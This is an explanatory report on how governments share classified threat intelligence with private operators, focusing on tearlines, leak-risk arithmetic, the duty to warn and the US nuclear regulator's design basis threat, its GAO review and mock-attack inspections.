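# Government sharing of classified threat intelligence with private operators of critical assets

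## Threat intelligence, classification and what an operator needs to know

Governments share classified threat intelligence with private companies so that those companies can defend assets a country depends on. Threat intelligence is information about who may attack, what they can do, what they want and what they are doing now. Private companies run much of what a foreign state might want to sabotage or rob, including nuclear power stations, electricity grids, banks and, more recently, the laboratories that train advanced AI models. A company that runs such an asset and must defend it is called an operator. An operator can watch its own fences and networks, but it has no good way to watch the foreign intelligence services that may be planning to get past them. The government's own intelligence agencies watch those services but keep most of what they learn secret.

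Without the classified intelligence, the operator chooses its defenses on incomplete evidence. It can overestimate the threat and pay for guards and equipment it never needs, or underestimate it and discover the mistake only during an attack. The agency could help it make a better estimate by sharing what it knows, but every disclosure puts the source of the intelligence at some risk.

### Who may read a secret

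In the US, *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets three levels of classification according to the harm a leak could reasonably be expected to do to national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The official who classifies a document must be able to identify or describe that damage, and must choose the lower level when in significant doubt about which applies.

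A person must meet three conditions to read classified intelligence. They must hold a security clearance, which means an agency has judged them eligible for access; they must have signed a nondisclosure agreement; and they must have a need to know, so even someone with a Top Secret clearance sees only what their job requires. Agencies are also supposed to establish the need for access before they start the clearance paperwork, which makes it awkward for a company to have staff cleared in advance in case relevant intelligence arrives.

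The rules also restrict where people can read classified intelligence. Under Obama's order, nobody may take classified papers off official premises without authorization, and an official who passes them outside the executive branch must ensure protection equivalent to the government's own. In practice, a company's cleared employee either travels to a government building or uses an approved room, typically one with controlled entry and a ban on phones. The documents and any notes stay there, so the employee can bring back only what he or she remembers and is allowed to repeat.

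*Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, lists classification among the main obstacles for companies. Clearances are expensive and time-consuming to obtain and keep, and many firms employ foreign citizens who cannot hold one.

Agencies accept the drawbacks of classification mostly to protect what they call sources and methods. A report that a foreign service has a certain tool may rest on one person who works there, or on one communications channel that the service believes to be private. If the service learns what the report contains, it can often work out where the information came from. The person may go to prison or die. The service stops using the channel, and the agency loses every later report it would have provided, including those on other subjects.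 Obama's order therefore lets information that would reveal a human source stay secret for longer than most secrets, which come up for release after 10 or at most 25 years.

The agencies' standard compromise is the tearline, a version of a report rewritten for release at a lower classification without revealing the source. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, set the rules for tearlines in a 2012 directive, *Tearline Production and Dissemination*. How useful a tearline is to an operator depends a good deal on which kind of knowledge the operator lacked.

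### Assessments, warnings and indicators

A capability assessment is a judgment of what an attacker is able to do, given its people, tools, skills, access and time, whether or not an attack is planned. It supports decisions that take years to carry out and are hard to reverse, such as how thick to build a wall, whether to connect a control room to the internet, and which suppliers to trust. Johnson and colleagues call this the strategic use of threat information, as an input to major changes in an organization's security architecture. Such assessments go out of date slowly, over years. An intelligence service rarely forgets how to do something it has learned, so an old assessment is more likely to understate the attacker's capability than to overstate it.

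A warning of a coming threat supports temporary measures, such as adding guards, canceling holidays, or switching off a remote connection for two weeks. Operators can't keep these up indefinitely, so they tire of warnings that don't give dates. US terrorism alerts come in two grades. ODNI defines an Elevated Alert as covering a credible threat that is general in timing and target, and an Imminent Alert as covering a credible threat that is specific and impending. Agencies that supply tearlines for these alerts must include the period for which the content applies, if they know it.

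An indicator is a technical trace of an attack that a defender can search for, such as an internet address or a file's fingerprint (a short code computed from its contents, also called a hash). It supports the narrowest decisions, such as whether to block an address or search last year's logs for a file. *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence* (Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2023) ranks indicators by how hard they are for an attacker to change, a scheme known as the Pyramid of Pain. File fingerprints are at the bottom because an attacker can change them just by recompiling the program. Addresses and domain names take somewhat more effort. Tools and habits of working are at the top because changing them may mean devising a new way to attack.

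Measured lifetimes of indicators vary widely. Netresec's *Optimizing IOC Retention Time* cites a 2022 study of hijacked household devices in which 90% of the attackers' control servers lasted less than five days. SANS Institute's *Adversary-Aware IOC Retention* (2025) found that domains lasted a median of 40 days for APT29, which works for Russian intelligence, and a mean of 591 days for the Chinese state group APT10. The comparison is rough because one figure is a median and the other a mean, and the APT10 sample had only 30 domains. The SANS paper also found that file fingerprints outlasted domains, contrary to the Pyramid of Pain. But it dated each file by its first and last upload to a public scanning site, and people may keep uploading a file long after attackers stop using it.

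Slow delivery uses up part of an indicator's useful life, even when no secrecy is involved. In *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026) sent 30 security vendors harmless but suspicious-looking programs containing traceable domain names. Vendors typically extracted the indicators within seconds, but only 17% of the vendors shared the results, and sharing often took hours to days. If a government adds a classification review, an address can easily reach operators after the attacker has stopped using it, though the same delay hardly matters for an assessment of the attacker's capabilities.

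### One invented report, step by step

Suppose a US agency produces a Top Secret report on a foreign intelligence service. The service has a working implant for the firmware (the built-in software that starts a device) of one manufacturer's routers. The implant survives restarts and ordinary updates. Installing it requires either an administrator's password or ten minutes with the router in a shipping warehouse. The service has used it twice, against telephone companies abroad, and has lately been collecting drawings of electrical substations. The agency's only source is one technician on a team of about thirty, but its analysts think the report is probably right.

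In a tearline, an unclassified version of the intelligence, the agency states that a state-sponsored actor can install malicious firmware on certain commercial routers and that the firmware may persist after updates. ODNI requires the facts and judgments in a tearline to be consistent with the original, so the agency may be vague but may not mislead. It may leave out, among other things, details that identify the source, counterintelligence information and material from sensitive foreign partners. Here it must omit the warehouse, because perhaps thirty people know about it and mentioning it could expose the source. It must also omit the country, the size of the team and the interest in substations. Without those details, a power company cannot tell that it is a likely target, so it will probably tighten its password rules but continue to accept router deliveries without checking them.

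The reader also loses most of the reasons to believe the report. When unevaluated threat information names a US target or a method of attack, ODNI has agencies mark the source as "potentially credible" or, if they know too little to judge, "undetermined." Agencies should also add whatever context they safely can, but they may not be able to add any if the report comes from a single technician.

**The indicator.** Later the agency obtains a copy of the implant and releases its fingerprint and the address of its control server. The power company can now act the same afternoon, provided it can read the firmware on its routers, which ordinary office antivirus software will not do. But the information is now less general. A clean search shows only that this build of the implant is absent from these machines, though a busy manager will be tempted to conclude that the company is safe. Paine and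 colleagues consider an indicator of little use without context, because a defender needs to know which attacker it belongs to, what role it plays and how long it is likely to stay valid. The agency cut some of that context from the tearline.

If operators use the indicator and routers around the world suddenly start rejecting the implant, the foreign intelligence service learns that someone has a copy. It can then recompile the code or move to another product, a reaction that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls "threat shifting."

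Finally, a regulator or the company's own security chief turns the finding into a requirement that routers on control networks refuse to start any firmware the manufacturer has not digitally signed. This is the most durable form of the finding, and anyone may read it, but it is also the furthest from the evidence. The rule is mandatory even though it rests on one unconfirmed source. An engineer who reads it five years later cannot tell whether it should also cover other equipment, whether it would stop an attacker who had stolen the manufacturer's signing key, or whether the danger has passed.

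A rule that described the attacker would keep more of the original capability assessment. An engineer can reason from "Assume an adversary who can alter equipment before delivery", and the rule need not reveal how anyone learned of that capability. This is an attacker assumption, a capability that the defender decides to plan against. It is the closest substitute for the capability assessment that can circulate widely, though an agency may still object to sharing it if the assumption is unusual enough to point to its source.

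### The arithmetic of leaks

Giving the full report to everyone who needs it is risky because each added recipient makes a leak more likely. If each recipient leaks with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak among n recipients is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Even if p is only 0.5%, that chance is about 9.5% for 20 recipients, passes 50% at 139, and reaches about 92% for 500.

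These figures leave out the harm that sharing prevents. Suppose, again for illustration, that losing the source would do 100 units of damage and each operator who reads the report avoids 0.2 units of expected damage.

| Recipients | Chance of a leak | Expected loss | Damage averted | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| 20 | 9.5% | 9.5 | 4 | −5.5 |
| 100 | 39.4% | 39.4 | 20 | −19.4 |
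| 500 | 91.8% | 91.8 | 100 | +8.2 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 99.3 | 200 | +100.7 |

The worst results in the table are for intermediate numbers of recipients. The source can only be lost once, so each further recipient adds less risk than the one before, while the benefits keep adding up. On these assumptions, an agency should tell either nobody or everybody, and sharing breaks even at about 450 recipients. This may partly explain why governments sometimes go straight from near-total secrecy to a public advisory.

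Real recipients differ, though, so briefing only some of them can be the best choice. If a handful of operators stand to lose far more than the rest, briefing only those few may be worth the risk. Recipients also differ in how likely they are to leak. Suppose that ten of the 500 recipients each leak with probability 10% and the other 490 with probability 0.3%, which keeps the average about the same. The chance of at least one leak is still 92%, but dropping those ten lowers it to 77%. Vetting people therefore reduces the risk, but vetting alone can do little once the list is long.

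The result also depends partly on the independence assumption. If recipients share an email system or a contractor, a single intrusion there may expose the whole group. The model also ignores how long information needs protecting. An indicator that will be worthless in a week needs protection only until then, whereas the technician's identity needs it for life. Finally, the model treats every leak as total, although a leaked tearline should do much less damage than a leaked report. A tearline is in effect an attempt to reduce the 100 units at stake rather than the 0.5%.

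The agency suffers the loss when a source is compromised, while the operator gets most of the benefit of a warning. Even an agency that weighed the two honestly would therefore also have some incentive to withhold more than is best for the country as a whole.

### When agencies must release or warn

The directives partly counter that tendency. ODNI generally requires agencies to include tearlines in intelligence reports that contain threat information, and wants the tearlines written for the broadest possible readership. An agency can request a tearline from another agency, which usually has seven days to answer, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to Americans or to the country, including its critical infrastructure. The originating agency must justify a refusal, and the requester can appeal to that agency's head and, as a last resort, to the Director of National Intelligence. But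 only intelligence agencies can use this procedure, so a utility that finds a tearline too vague has to persuade one of them to ask on its behalf.

In an emergency, Obama's order lets agency heads disclose classified information to people without clearances when lives are in imminent danger or the defense of the country requires it. They must disclose as little as possible to as few people as possible, and the information stays classified afterward.

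A stronger obligation applies to threats against people. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Intelligence Agencies Have a "Duty to Warn" Endangered Persons* (2015), noted that the obligation goes back several decades in principle. It became formal policy in July 2015 with ODNI's *Duty to Warn*. An agency that acquires credible and specific information about an impending killing, serious bodily injury or kidnapping must warn the intended victim or those responsible for the victim's protection. The duty covers foreigners and cases where the target is a place of business. Agencies should prepare an unclassified tearline where possible, and may deliver it anonymously if there is no other way to protect the source. They should resolve doubtful cases in favor of warning.

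The exceptions are wide, however. An agency may waive the duty if the intended victim already knows of the threat, if the victim is a terrorist or drug trafficker, or if a warning would unduly endanger US personnel, sources, methods or operations. The officer who decides on a waiver must be someone other than the one who confirms that the threat is credible. But the directive gives nobody a right to sue, and outsiders can hardly check how agencies apply it. *The Intelligence Agencies' "Duty to Warn"*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes the institute's lawsuit for records on whether the agencies had warned Jamal Khashoggi, the journalist whom Saudi agents killed in 2018. The CIA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and ODNI would neither confirm nor deny that they had such records.

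For most operators, the larger gap is in which threats the duty to warn covers. It does not cover theft of designs, a hidden foothold in a control network or the copying of an AI developer's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), unless someone also means to hurt people. The leader of a team at RAND, a policy research organization, argued in Defense One (2022) that it may be time to extend the duty to cyberattacks and theft of intellectual property, which the Director of National Intelligence could do by amending the directive. An extended duty would still produce warnings rather than capability assessments, so it would help an operator that an agency already knew to be a target but do little for one deciding what to build.

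Because agencies have so much discretion, operators' access has depended on arrangements made for particular industries. The US nuclear regulator uses intelligence to write a design basis threat, which describes the attacker a site must be able to defeat, and plant staff without clearances can read protected details as Safeguards Information. For defense contractors, the government tried supplying classified signatures, which are indicators written as rules that a machine can apply to network traffic. Electric utilities pool reports and sensor data through their industry's information sharing and analysis center. Companies that share such data also rely on the liability protections in a 2015 law, which last only until December 11, 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Elsewhere, agencies have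 cleared selected company staff for briefings or published warnings for everyone, and banks have hired testers to attack them using methods drawn from intelligence on real groups.

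## How the US nuclear regulator turns intelligence into a required attacker

Since the late 1970s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants in the US, has described in writing the attackers that operators must plan against. This description, the design basis threat (DBT), covers the attackers' number, training, weapons and tactics. Each operator designs a defense against them, and the NRC approves the plan. The NRC then sends a team to attack the plant with simulated weapons. The operator never needs to see the intelligence behind the description.

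The arrangement relies heavily on the judgment of the people who write the DBT. They have to assess from the evidence what terrorists can do, and also decide as a matter of policy what a private company should have to stop. Much of the argument about the DBT since 2001 has been over whether NRC let the policy decision influence its assessment of the evidence.

### From intelligence reports to a staff proposal

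The NRC collects no intelligence itself. NRC's *Threat Assessment* describes a small liaison branch that is in routine contact with the CIA, the FBI, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Department of Energy and others, and follows terrorist tactics around the world. Every 12 months, the branch tells the five commissioners who head the agency whether the design basis threat (DBT) is still valid. If something important casts doubt on it sooner, the staff notify them immediately.

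The fullest public account of how the analysts work is GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The analysts start from a capability that some group has shown somewhere, such as a weapon or a tactic. Under a screening procedure that they began developing in 1999, they first discard anything already in the DBT and anything that a foreign military would be more likely to use than a terrorist group. They then ask several questions about what remains:

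- Which groups have shown the capability, and do any of them operate in the US?
- Did they show it in a stable country, or in one with an insurgency or civil war?
- How often have they used it, and how easily can someone buy it, openly or on the black market?
- What was the target, and was it as well guarded as a nuclear plant?

A country's stability matters because the NRC expects plotters in the US to have more trouble keeping their plans secret and getting supplies than plotters in a country at war. That seems reasonable, but it also gives less weight to evidence from the places with the most heavily armed attacks. If a capability passes the questions, the analysts may ask the intelligence agencies for more detail before deciding whether to recommend it to the Commission.

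Choosing the number of attackers took a lot of judgment. Most terrorist attacks had happened abroad, and GAO found that intelligence about nuclear plants in particular was very limited, so the analysts reasoned from attacks on other targets. NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the notice accompanying a revision of the public rule, describes a statistical study of group size in hundreds of attacks, including the few very large ones, and a separate review of the small number of assaults on protected facilities. The analysts chose a number within the size range of most known terrorist cells. They considered a larger number but decided that a cell that size would be more likely to get caught before it could strike. They also judged that several cells like those of September 11, 2001 would not necessarily all attack one plant.

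Intelligence and law enforcement officials told GAO that they had no information contradicting these conclusions, but stressed how uncertain the size of an attack was. So even analysts with access to secret databases estimated that size largely by analogy.

Some other characteristics are based more on engineering than on intelligence. The analysts limited the weight each attacker carries because a heavy load slows people down and a fairly small amount of explosive can do a lot of damage. They chose a boat bomb big enough to badly damage a plant's water intake, since a larger one would add little.

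### What the public rule states

The legal requirement is in 10 CFR 73.1, a section of the federal regulations that anyone can read. It contains one DBT for the theft of material that could go into a nuclear weapon and another for radiological sabotage, meaning an attack that could expose the public to radiation. Power plants have to defend against sabotage. Under the text that NRC adopted in 2007, the saboteurs can:

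- attack as one group through a single entry point, as several groups through several, or as individuals;
- kill, and accept being killed;
- identify the equipment or locations they need for a successful attack;
- get active or passive help from an insider;
- travel by land or water, and combine an assault with a truck bomb or boat bomb;
- use incapacitating agents;
- attack the plant's computers.

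The rule doesn't give the number of attackers, the size of the bombs or the exact weapons. NRC keeps those details in "adversary characteristics documents" and regulatory guides, which it protects as classified or as Safeguards Information. The 2007 revision made the public text less informative in one respect by dropping the phrases "several persons" and "small group." NRC considered them too subjective to be useful and wanted more flexibility in describing the attacking force.

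NRC maintains that the public rule contains everything a plant must legally do and that the protected documents are only guidance. It can therefore change the list of weapons without a public rulemaking, provided the new list fits the rule's broad wording. Some commenters called this secret rulemaking. NRC answered that people could give their views on the right number of attackers without knowing the current one, and that many had. In practice, an operator can hardly treat the details as optional, because NRC's mock attackers match the numbers and weapons that the protected description specifies.

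### From the assessed threat to the required threat

The commissioners decide the DBT by majority vote. For the 2003 revision, they had the staff's threat assessments and proposals, a summary of outside comments and the industry's cost estimates, and they also spoke directly to intelligence agencies. NRC's *Voting Summary* for the 2007 rule records that four commissioners voted in favor and a fifth, Jaczko, approved it in part and disapproved it in part.

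The NRC bases the design basis threat (DBT) on characteristics "against which a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend," not on the worst possible attack. This test can exclude a capability that everyone agrees is real. Even after September 11, the NRC left out air attack, reasoning that shooting down aircraft takes military weapons, such as ground-based missiles, and is the job of the armed forces and aviation authorities. It did order plants to prepare to limit the damage from large fires and explosions. Roughly 820 of the 919 public comments on the 2007 rule favored shields of steel beams and cables, known as "beamhenges," or similar barriers. The NRC rejected them because it thought existing measures were enough.

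An older rule also excuses plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States," whether a foreign government or someone else. NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, adopted it in 1967 amid fears that Cuba would attack reactors in Florida. In 2007 NRC explained that the DBT depends on what attackers can do, whatever their nationality or sponsor. But analysts discard capabilities typical of a foreign military in their first round of screening, which removes much of what a state could bring to an attack. An attacker description made this way would be less useful to a company worried mainly about foreign intelligence services, as an AI developer may be.

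The operator learns only the outcome of the vote. If a weapon is missing from the list of weapons it must defend against, the operator cannot tell whether the analysts saw no sign of terrorists using it, thought it too rare to matter, or recommended including it and were overruled. An operator that knew its regulator had voted against including a credible weapon might buy some protection anyway, or ask the local police to plan for it.

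### GAO's review of the 2003 revision

NRC revised the DBT in April 2003 in response to the September 11 attacks. GAO examined the revision between November 2004 and January 2006 at the request of Christopher Shays, who chaired a House subcommittee on national security. Its investigators compared the draft NRC circulated in January 2003 with the staff's April proposal and the Commission's decision. They also read the commissioners' written votes and interviewed three of the four who took part. The investigators saw the protected details, but the public report omits the numbers and the names of the weapons.

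GAO called the process "generally logical and well defined." Its main concern was how NRC had consulted the industry. NRC had sent the January draft to operators, state governments and other federal agencies, and the analysts who were still assessing the intelligence also handled the replies. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade group, objected to several proposed characteristics.

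| Characteristic | NEI's objection to the draft | Staff proposal, April 2003 | Commission's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | None reported | Increase, within the range of most known terrorist cells | Accepted |
| Truck bomb | Improbable; police would probably detect it; some sites lacked the land to keep it far enough away | Smaller than in the draft, at the size NEI had suggested | Accepted, though one commissioner wanted the larger bomb |
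| Weapons | One would make existing bullet-resistant shielding obsolete; another would cost $1 million to $7 million per site, plus up to $2 million a year | Several weapons removed, but one kept that NEI opposed | Two more removed, including that one |
| Violent insider | $2 million to $8 million per site for equipment, plus $5 million a year for staff | Kept | Kept, but plants could reduce the likelihood by screening and monitoring employees |
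| Weight carried per attacker | None reported | Based on attackers' need to move quickly | Reduced |

Every change in the table after the January draft made the attacker weaker or easier to plan for. The analysts resisted the industry on the insider and on one weapon, which they described as a staple of terrorist arsenals since the 1970s. But they cut the truck bomb to exactly the size NEI had suggested, explaining that terrorists had rarely used bombs as large as the one in the draft and that including one would not be reasonable or practical. By judging what was practical, the threat analysts went beyond the evidence on how often large bombs had been used and made a decision that belonged to the commissioners.

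The head of the threat staff told GAO that NRC had not made changes solely because of the industry's views, and other officials attributed the changes to further analysis of the intelligence. GAO didn't claim to have disproved this, but it concluded that the process had created the appearance of industry influence. It noted that the staff had made changes the industry wanted "even though the intelligence information had not changed." Analysts can honestly change their minds after rereading the same reports, but doing so just after hearing what the defenses would cost looks bad.

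The Commission made its own changes more openly but did not explain them much better. The commissioners removed two weapons for which the staff had good evidence. One had been found in weapons caches inside the US, and the other was easy to obtain and appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The commissioners gave no reason for the removal in the memorandum recording their decision. In their individual votes, one commissioner considered the weapons typical of an enemy of the United States, while another accepted that their use had become more likely but wanted the staff to study whether private guards could reasonably cope with them. A commissioner who would have kept both weapons told GAO that protection against one of them was affordable.

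GAO agreed that the commissioners were entitled to decide what was reasonable, but objected that they had never settled on criteria, such as whether the cost of a defense counts or how much help a plant can expect from the police. The commissioners had asked NRC's lawyers to set out what makes an attacker an enemy of the United States. The lawyers wrote an analysis, but it was not a paper for the Commission to approve.

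GAO recommended that another office handle consultation and that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria. NRC neither agreed nor disagreed. It replied that it had consulted and analyzed at the same time only to move quickly after September 11, and had since returned to finishing the analysis before consulting. GAO later reported that a different branch would now make the initial evaluation of outside comments. NRC continued to oppose detailed criteria, arguing again in the 2007 rule that they would unduly limit the Commission's judgment. The threat assessment is better insulated than it was in 2003, but outsiders still have little way to check how the Commission gets from the assessment to the requirement.

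### What private guards can be asked to defeat

In a February 2006 letter to NRC's chairman, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, complained that the agency defined the threat to suit the plants' guard forces instead of requiring guard forces that could meet the actual threat (POGO 2006). By POGO's account, plants had to prepare for three attackers before September 11 and for only five afterward. NRC does not disclose the number. POGO wanted plants to prepare for at least a squad, which it put at 12 to 14 people, based on US special forces. It also understood that the Commission had voted 3 to 1 against making plants defend against rocket-propelled grenades.

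POGO made two points that do not depend on secret numbers. First, the Department of Energy also used private guards at its nuclear weapons sites, and by POGO's estimate expected them to defeat a DBT more than three times as large as the one for nuclear plants. Second, plants could not count on outside help arriving in time. Security experts POGO consulted thought a suicidal attack on a reactor or fuel pool would be over in 3 to 10 minutes, whereas outside forces would need one and a half to two hours to arrive, get briefed and start fighting.

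In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*, given to Shays's subcommittee, POGO's director said GAO's review detailed the industry's "inappropriate influence" on NRC. GAO had found only the appearance and the possibility of such influence.

When some commenters on the 2007 rule wanted plants to prepare for 19 attackers, as on September 11, NRC pointed to a government report that had counted four separate hijackings. It acknowledged that the FBI had treated them as one act by four coordinated teams. Its main argument about the guards was that private guards generally have only the weapons available to civilians, so a design basis threat (DBT) that called for military weapons would demand something no operator could lawfully do. NRC also expected guards facing a stronger force to keep fighting with reduced effectiveness while police and federal agencies responded. It declined to set a fixed boundary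 between the company's duty and the government's, which it thought was neither possible nor desirable.

The legal argument is convincing for aircraft but weaker for the weapons the Commission struck out in 2003, because one commissioner thought plants could afford to protect against at least one of them.

NRC officials responded to the comparison with nuclear weapons sites by telling GAO that stealing a weapon would have worse consequences than sabotaging a power plant, and would be harder because the thieves would have to escape. That seems fair, but GAO found that NRC's requirements were also generally weaker than the Department of Energy's less demanding DBT for sabotage at sites more like power plants. Energy's DBT included weapons that NRC's did not, although the two agencies had relied on similar intelligence about the size of terrorist cells and truck bombs. This is probably the best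 public evidence that policy, as well as intelligence, determines how strong the required attacker is.

A 1987 court ruling bars NRC from considering economic factors when it decides what level of protection is adequate, and NRC stated that it had not done so in the 2007 rulemaking. But the 2007 rule largely carried over the 2003 requirements, and GAO found that individual commissioners had emphasized factors such as cost in their 2003 votes. NRC also reserved the right to weigh the relative costs of different ways of meeting the rule when it writes the protected guidance. That guidance also lists the attacker's specific weapons, so outsiders cannot see how well NRC keeps cost out of its decisions about adequate protection.

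Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argued in court that the scope of the DBT should not depend on what private guards can reasonably do. A federal appeals court rejected the challenge in 2009.

### Testing plants with mock attacks

NRC checks the defenses with force-on-force inspections. GAO reported in 2005 that NRC gave a plant 8 to 12 weeks' notice and then typically staged three mock attacks over three days. A trained team tried to reach a "target set," the smallest group of components whose destruction would release radiation. Guards and attackers fired lasers that recorded hits. NRC had started to inspect each site every three years instead of every eight, and by November 2005 it had tested 20 of the 65 sites against the new DBT.

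The NRC reported that plants had generally done well, but the exceptions were serious. At one site, the attackers destroyed three of four targeted components before the guards could stop them.

GAO's investigators watched another site struggle in three exercises. The site had left its control room and spent fuel pool off its list of targets. Some or all of the attackers got inside the protected area each time, and they reached their targets in two exercises, although it was unclear whether guards had "killed" them first. The guards knew how many attackers the DBT included, and in two of the exercises they left their outdoor positions once they had accounted for that many, leaving a hole in the perimeter uncovered. Doing this in a real attack would be dangerous. The company told GAO that it then spent $37 million in six months on improvements, including raising its guard posts, demolishing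 buildings that could hide attackers and moving more guards inside. The site passed a second inspection.

The tests had other artificial features. Attacks usually began soon after the agreed window opened. During a safety check before one exercise, an employee made gestures that may have revealed that evening's targets. Each exercise ended when the guards won, so a plant with strong outer defenses might never have its inner ones tested. The exercises also did not directly test how local police would respond, even though NRC relies on outside forces for anything beyond the DBT.

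Even a perfectly realistic test can show only that a plant would defeat the attacker described in the design basis threat (DBT). GAO warned that plants had designed their security around the DBT, so their ability to stop a real attack depended on how closely the attackers matched it. The Commission had recently approved exercises with stronger attackers, but only for plants that volunteered and had clearly defeated the mock attackers in their first two exercises.

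### How quickly the description changes

After September 11, the NRC took about 19 months to order plants to meet a new design basis threat. It gave them another 18 months to put the new defenses in place, so the deadline fell a little over three years after the attacks. The NRC issued a further order on attackers' characteristics in March 2006, and the public rule followed in 2007.

The guidance has changed much more slowly. Regulatory Guide 5.69, which explains how to apply the sabotage DBT when designing a plant's security, dates from 2007. *Guidance for the Application of Radiological Sabotage Design-Basis Threat* (2022), NRC's public notice of the first revision, gives the timetable. NRC sent a draft to operators and other parties with clearance in December 2015 and took comments until March 2016. The Commission approved the text, with edits, in November 2021, and NRC issued it in March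 2022. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, had complained about the delay almost five years earlier, in 2017.

It is hard to say how much harm this did. NRC said the revision clarified points that had come up in inspections and mock attacks, and aligned the attackers' characteristics with security requirements that had changed since 2007, so it may have contained little new intelligence. Cleared operators had seen the draft in 2015, and NRC could still warn plants through threat advisories or impose urgent changes by order. The guide is Safeguards Information, so outsiders cannot check whether plants spent those years preparing for an outdated attacker.

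Some of the slowness is deliberate. In 2003 the Commission promised operators a period of "regulatory stability" so they could adjust to the changes it had just made. Capability assessments also go out of date slowly, so a delay of a year or two may do little harm. But that hardly justifies the more than five and a half years that passed between the end of the comment period and the Commission's approval.

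### The security rules proposed in 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed NRC to revise its reactor security rules to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to "credible risks." NRC announced its proposal on June 23, 2026, and took comments until July 27. It had apparently not finalized the proposal by October 28, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reported that a different rule, on licensing reactor designs, was the first major change to reactor regulations that NRC had finalized under the order.

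NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would keep the DBT as the attacker that power plants must defend against, but would give operators more freedom in how they do it. It would drop the current minimum of ten armed responders at each plant. Operators would hold two tactical drills a year instead of four, and each guard would take part in a full mock attack once every three years instead of once a year, though each plant would still stage at least one annually. NRC expects net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, nearly all of it for the industry.

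The proposal would also let plants rely partly or entirely on off-site police or other armed responders, although a plant that relied on them entirely would first need the Commission's approval. POGO's objection about response times would then apply to the required defense, not just to the backup. If public forces can count toward that defense, it is also less obvious why the attacker in the DBT should be no stronger than private guards can handle.

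For new reactors, the DBT could determine whether a plant needs guards at all. Under the proposal, an operator would analyze whether attackers with the capabilities in the DBT could cause a release of radiation above set limits. If they could not, even with nobody intervening, the plant would be exempt from most standard physical security requirements, including armed response. That would reward designers for building reactors that are hard to sabotage, but it would also make mistakes in the DBT more serious. If the DBT underestimated how much explosive attackers would carry, for instance, guards at an existing plant might still resist, but a new plant might have no guards, and its operator could find it difficult to add defenses after construction.

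## Who at a nuclear plant may read the threat documents

The people who design a plant's fences, guard posts and vehicle barriers need the numbers that the public version of the design basis threat (DBT) leaves out, such as how many attackers to expect and how big a truck bomb to plan for. Most of them have no security clearance. NRC gives them the numbers as Safeguards Information (SGI), a category of unclassified but protected information that Congress created for nuclear security. A few managers hold clearances and can read classified threat reports when NRC agrees that they need to.

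### What Safeguards Information covers

Congress created the category in June 1980 by adding section 147 to the Atomic Energy Act. The section, now in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, requires the NRC to prohibit unauthorized disclosure of a licensee's detailed security measures, its procedures for tracking nuclear material and the location of certain equipment vital to safety. The information qualifies only if its release could reasonably be expected to do significant harm to public safety or national defense by making theft, diversion or sabotage significantly more likely.

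The section also requires NRC to apply only the minimum restrictions needed. Whenever NRC issues a new SGI regulation, it must explain to Congress why disclosure would do harm and why the restrictions go no further than necessary. It cannot use the section to keep information from the responsible congressional committees, and courts can review its decisions about what the section covers.

The legal test for SGI is whether a leak would help someone attack a plant. The test doesn't cover the main reason agencies classify threat reports, which is that a leak could expose an informant or a tapped communications channel. NRC therefore has to remove the sources from a threat description before it can treat it as SGI. The result is much like a tearline, except that the reader must still keep it locked up.

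Section 147 mentions only a plant's own defenses. The NRC extended protection to descriptions of attackers by regulation. Its list of protected material, in eCFR's *Protection of Safeguards Information*, includes the "adversary characteristics document" and the guidance on applying the DBT, along with security plans, alarm layouts, patrol schedules, lock combinations and the arrival times of outside forces. The NRC presumably reasoned that anyone who knew which attacker a plant had to defeat could guess which attacker would overwhelm it.

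NRC restricts only some of its security guidance this way. *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Requirements for Physical Protection of Licensed Activities* (2024), an NRC draft for newer reactor designs, lists the existing guides on contingency plans, applying the sabotage DBT and physical protection programs as SGI. The guides on cybersecurity programs and insiders are not restricted this way. A planner can therefore find much of the method in public documents and needs protected ones mainly for the details of the attack and the response.

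An engineer needs little of the threat intelligence to place a vehicle barrier. The public rule alone is not enough to work out where the barrier should go, but an engineer who knows the size of the bomb can calculate it. The distance at which a blast wave weakens to a given pressure grows roughly with the cube root of the charge, so a bomb eight times as large needs about twice the distance. Knowing which group once built such a bomb, or who told the CIA about it, would not change the result. That evidence would matter more to a manager considering paying for protection beyond the legal minimum.

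### How an employee gets access

Under the regulation, a reader must have a need to know and must pass an FBI criminal history check, which requires fingerprints. The reader must also be trustworthy and reliable, which a background check normally determines. Some officials are exempt from both checks because of their occupation.

The company applies most of these conditions itself, though they resemble the ones for a clearance. A person responsible for protecting the information decides whether a colleague needs it for the job, and the plant decides whether the results of the checks are acceptable. A security manager who wants a structural engineer to see the bomb size does not have to wait for a federal investigator to interview the engineer's neighbors. The NRC also requires an FBI check for anyone who enters a plant without an escort, so many employees have already passed one. The regulation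 does not require US citizenship, which should help engineering firms that employ foreigners.

Plants also have to share some of this information with outsiders. A plant that expects help from the county sheriff may need to explain what kind of attack the deputies would face. The eCFR presumes that police forces' existing procedures for protecting information are adequate, so the plant does not have to inspect them.

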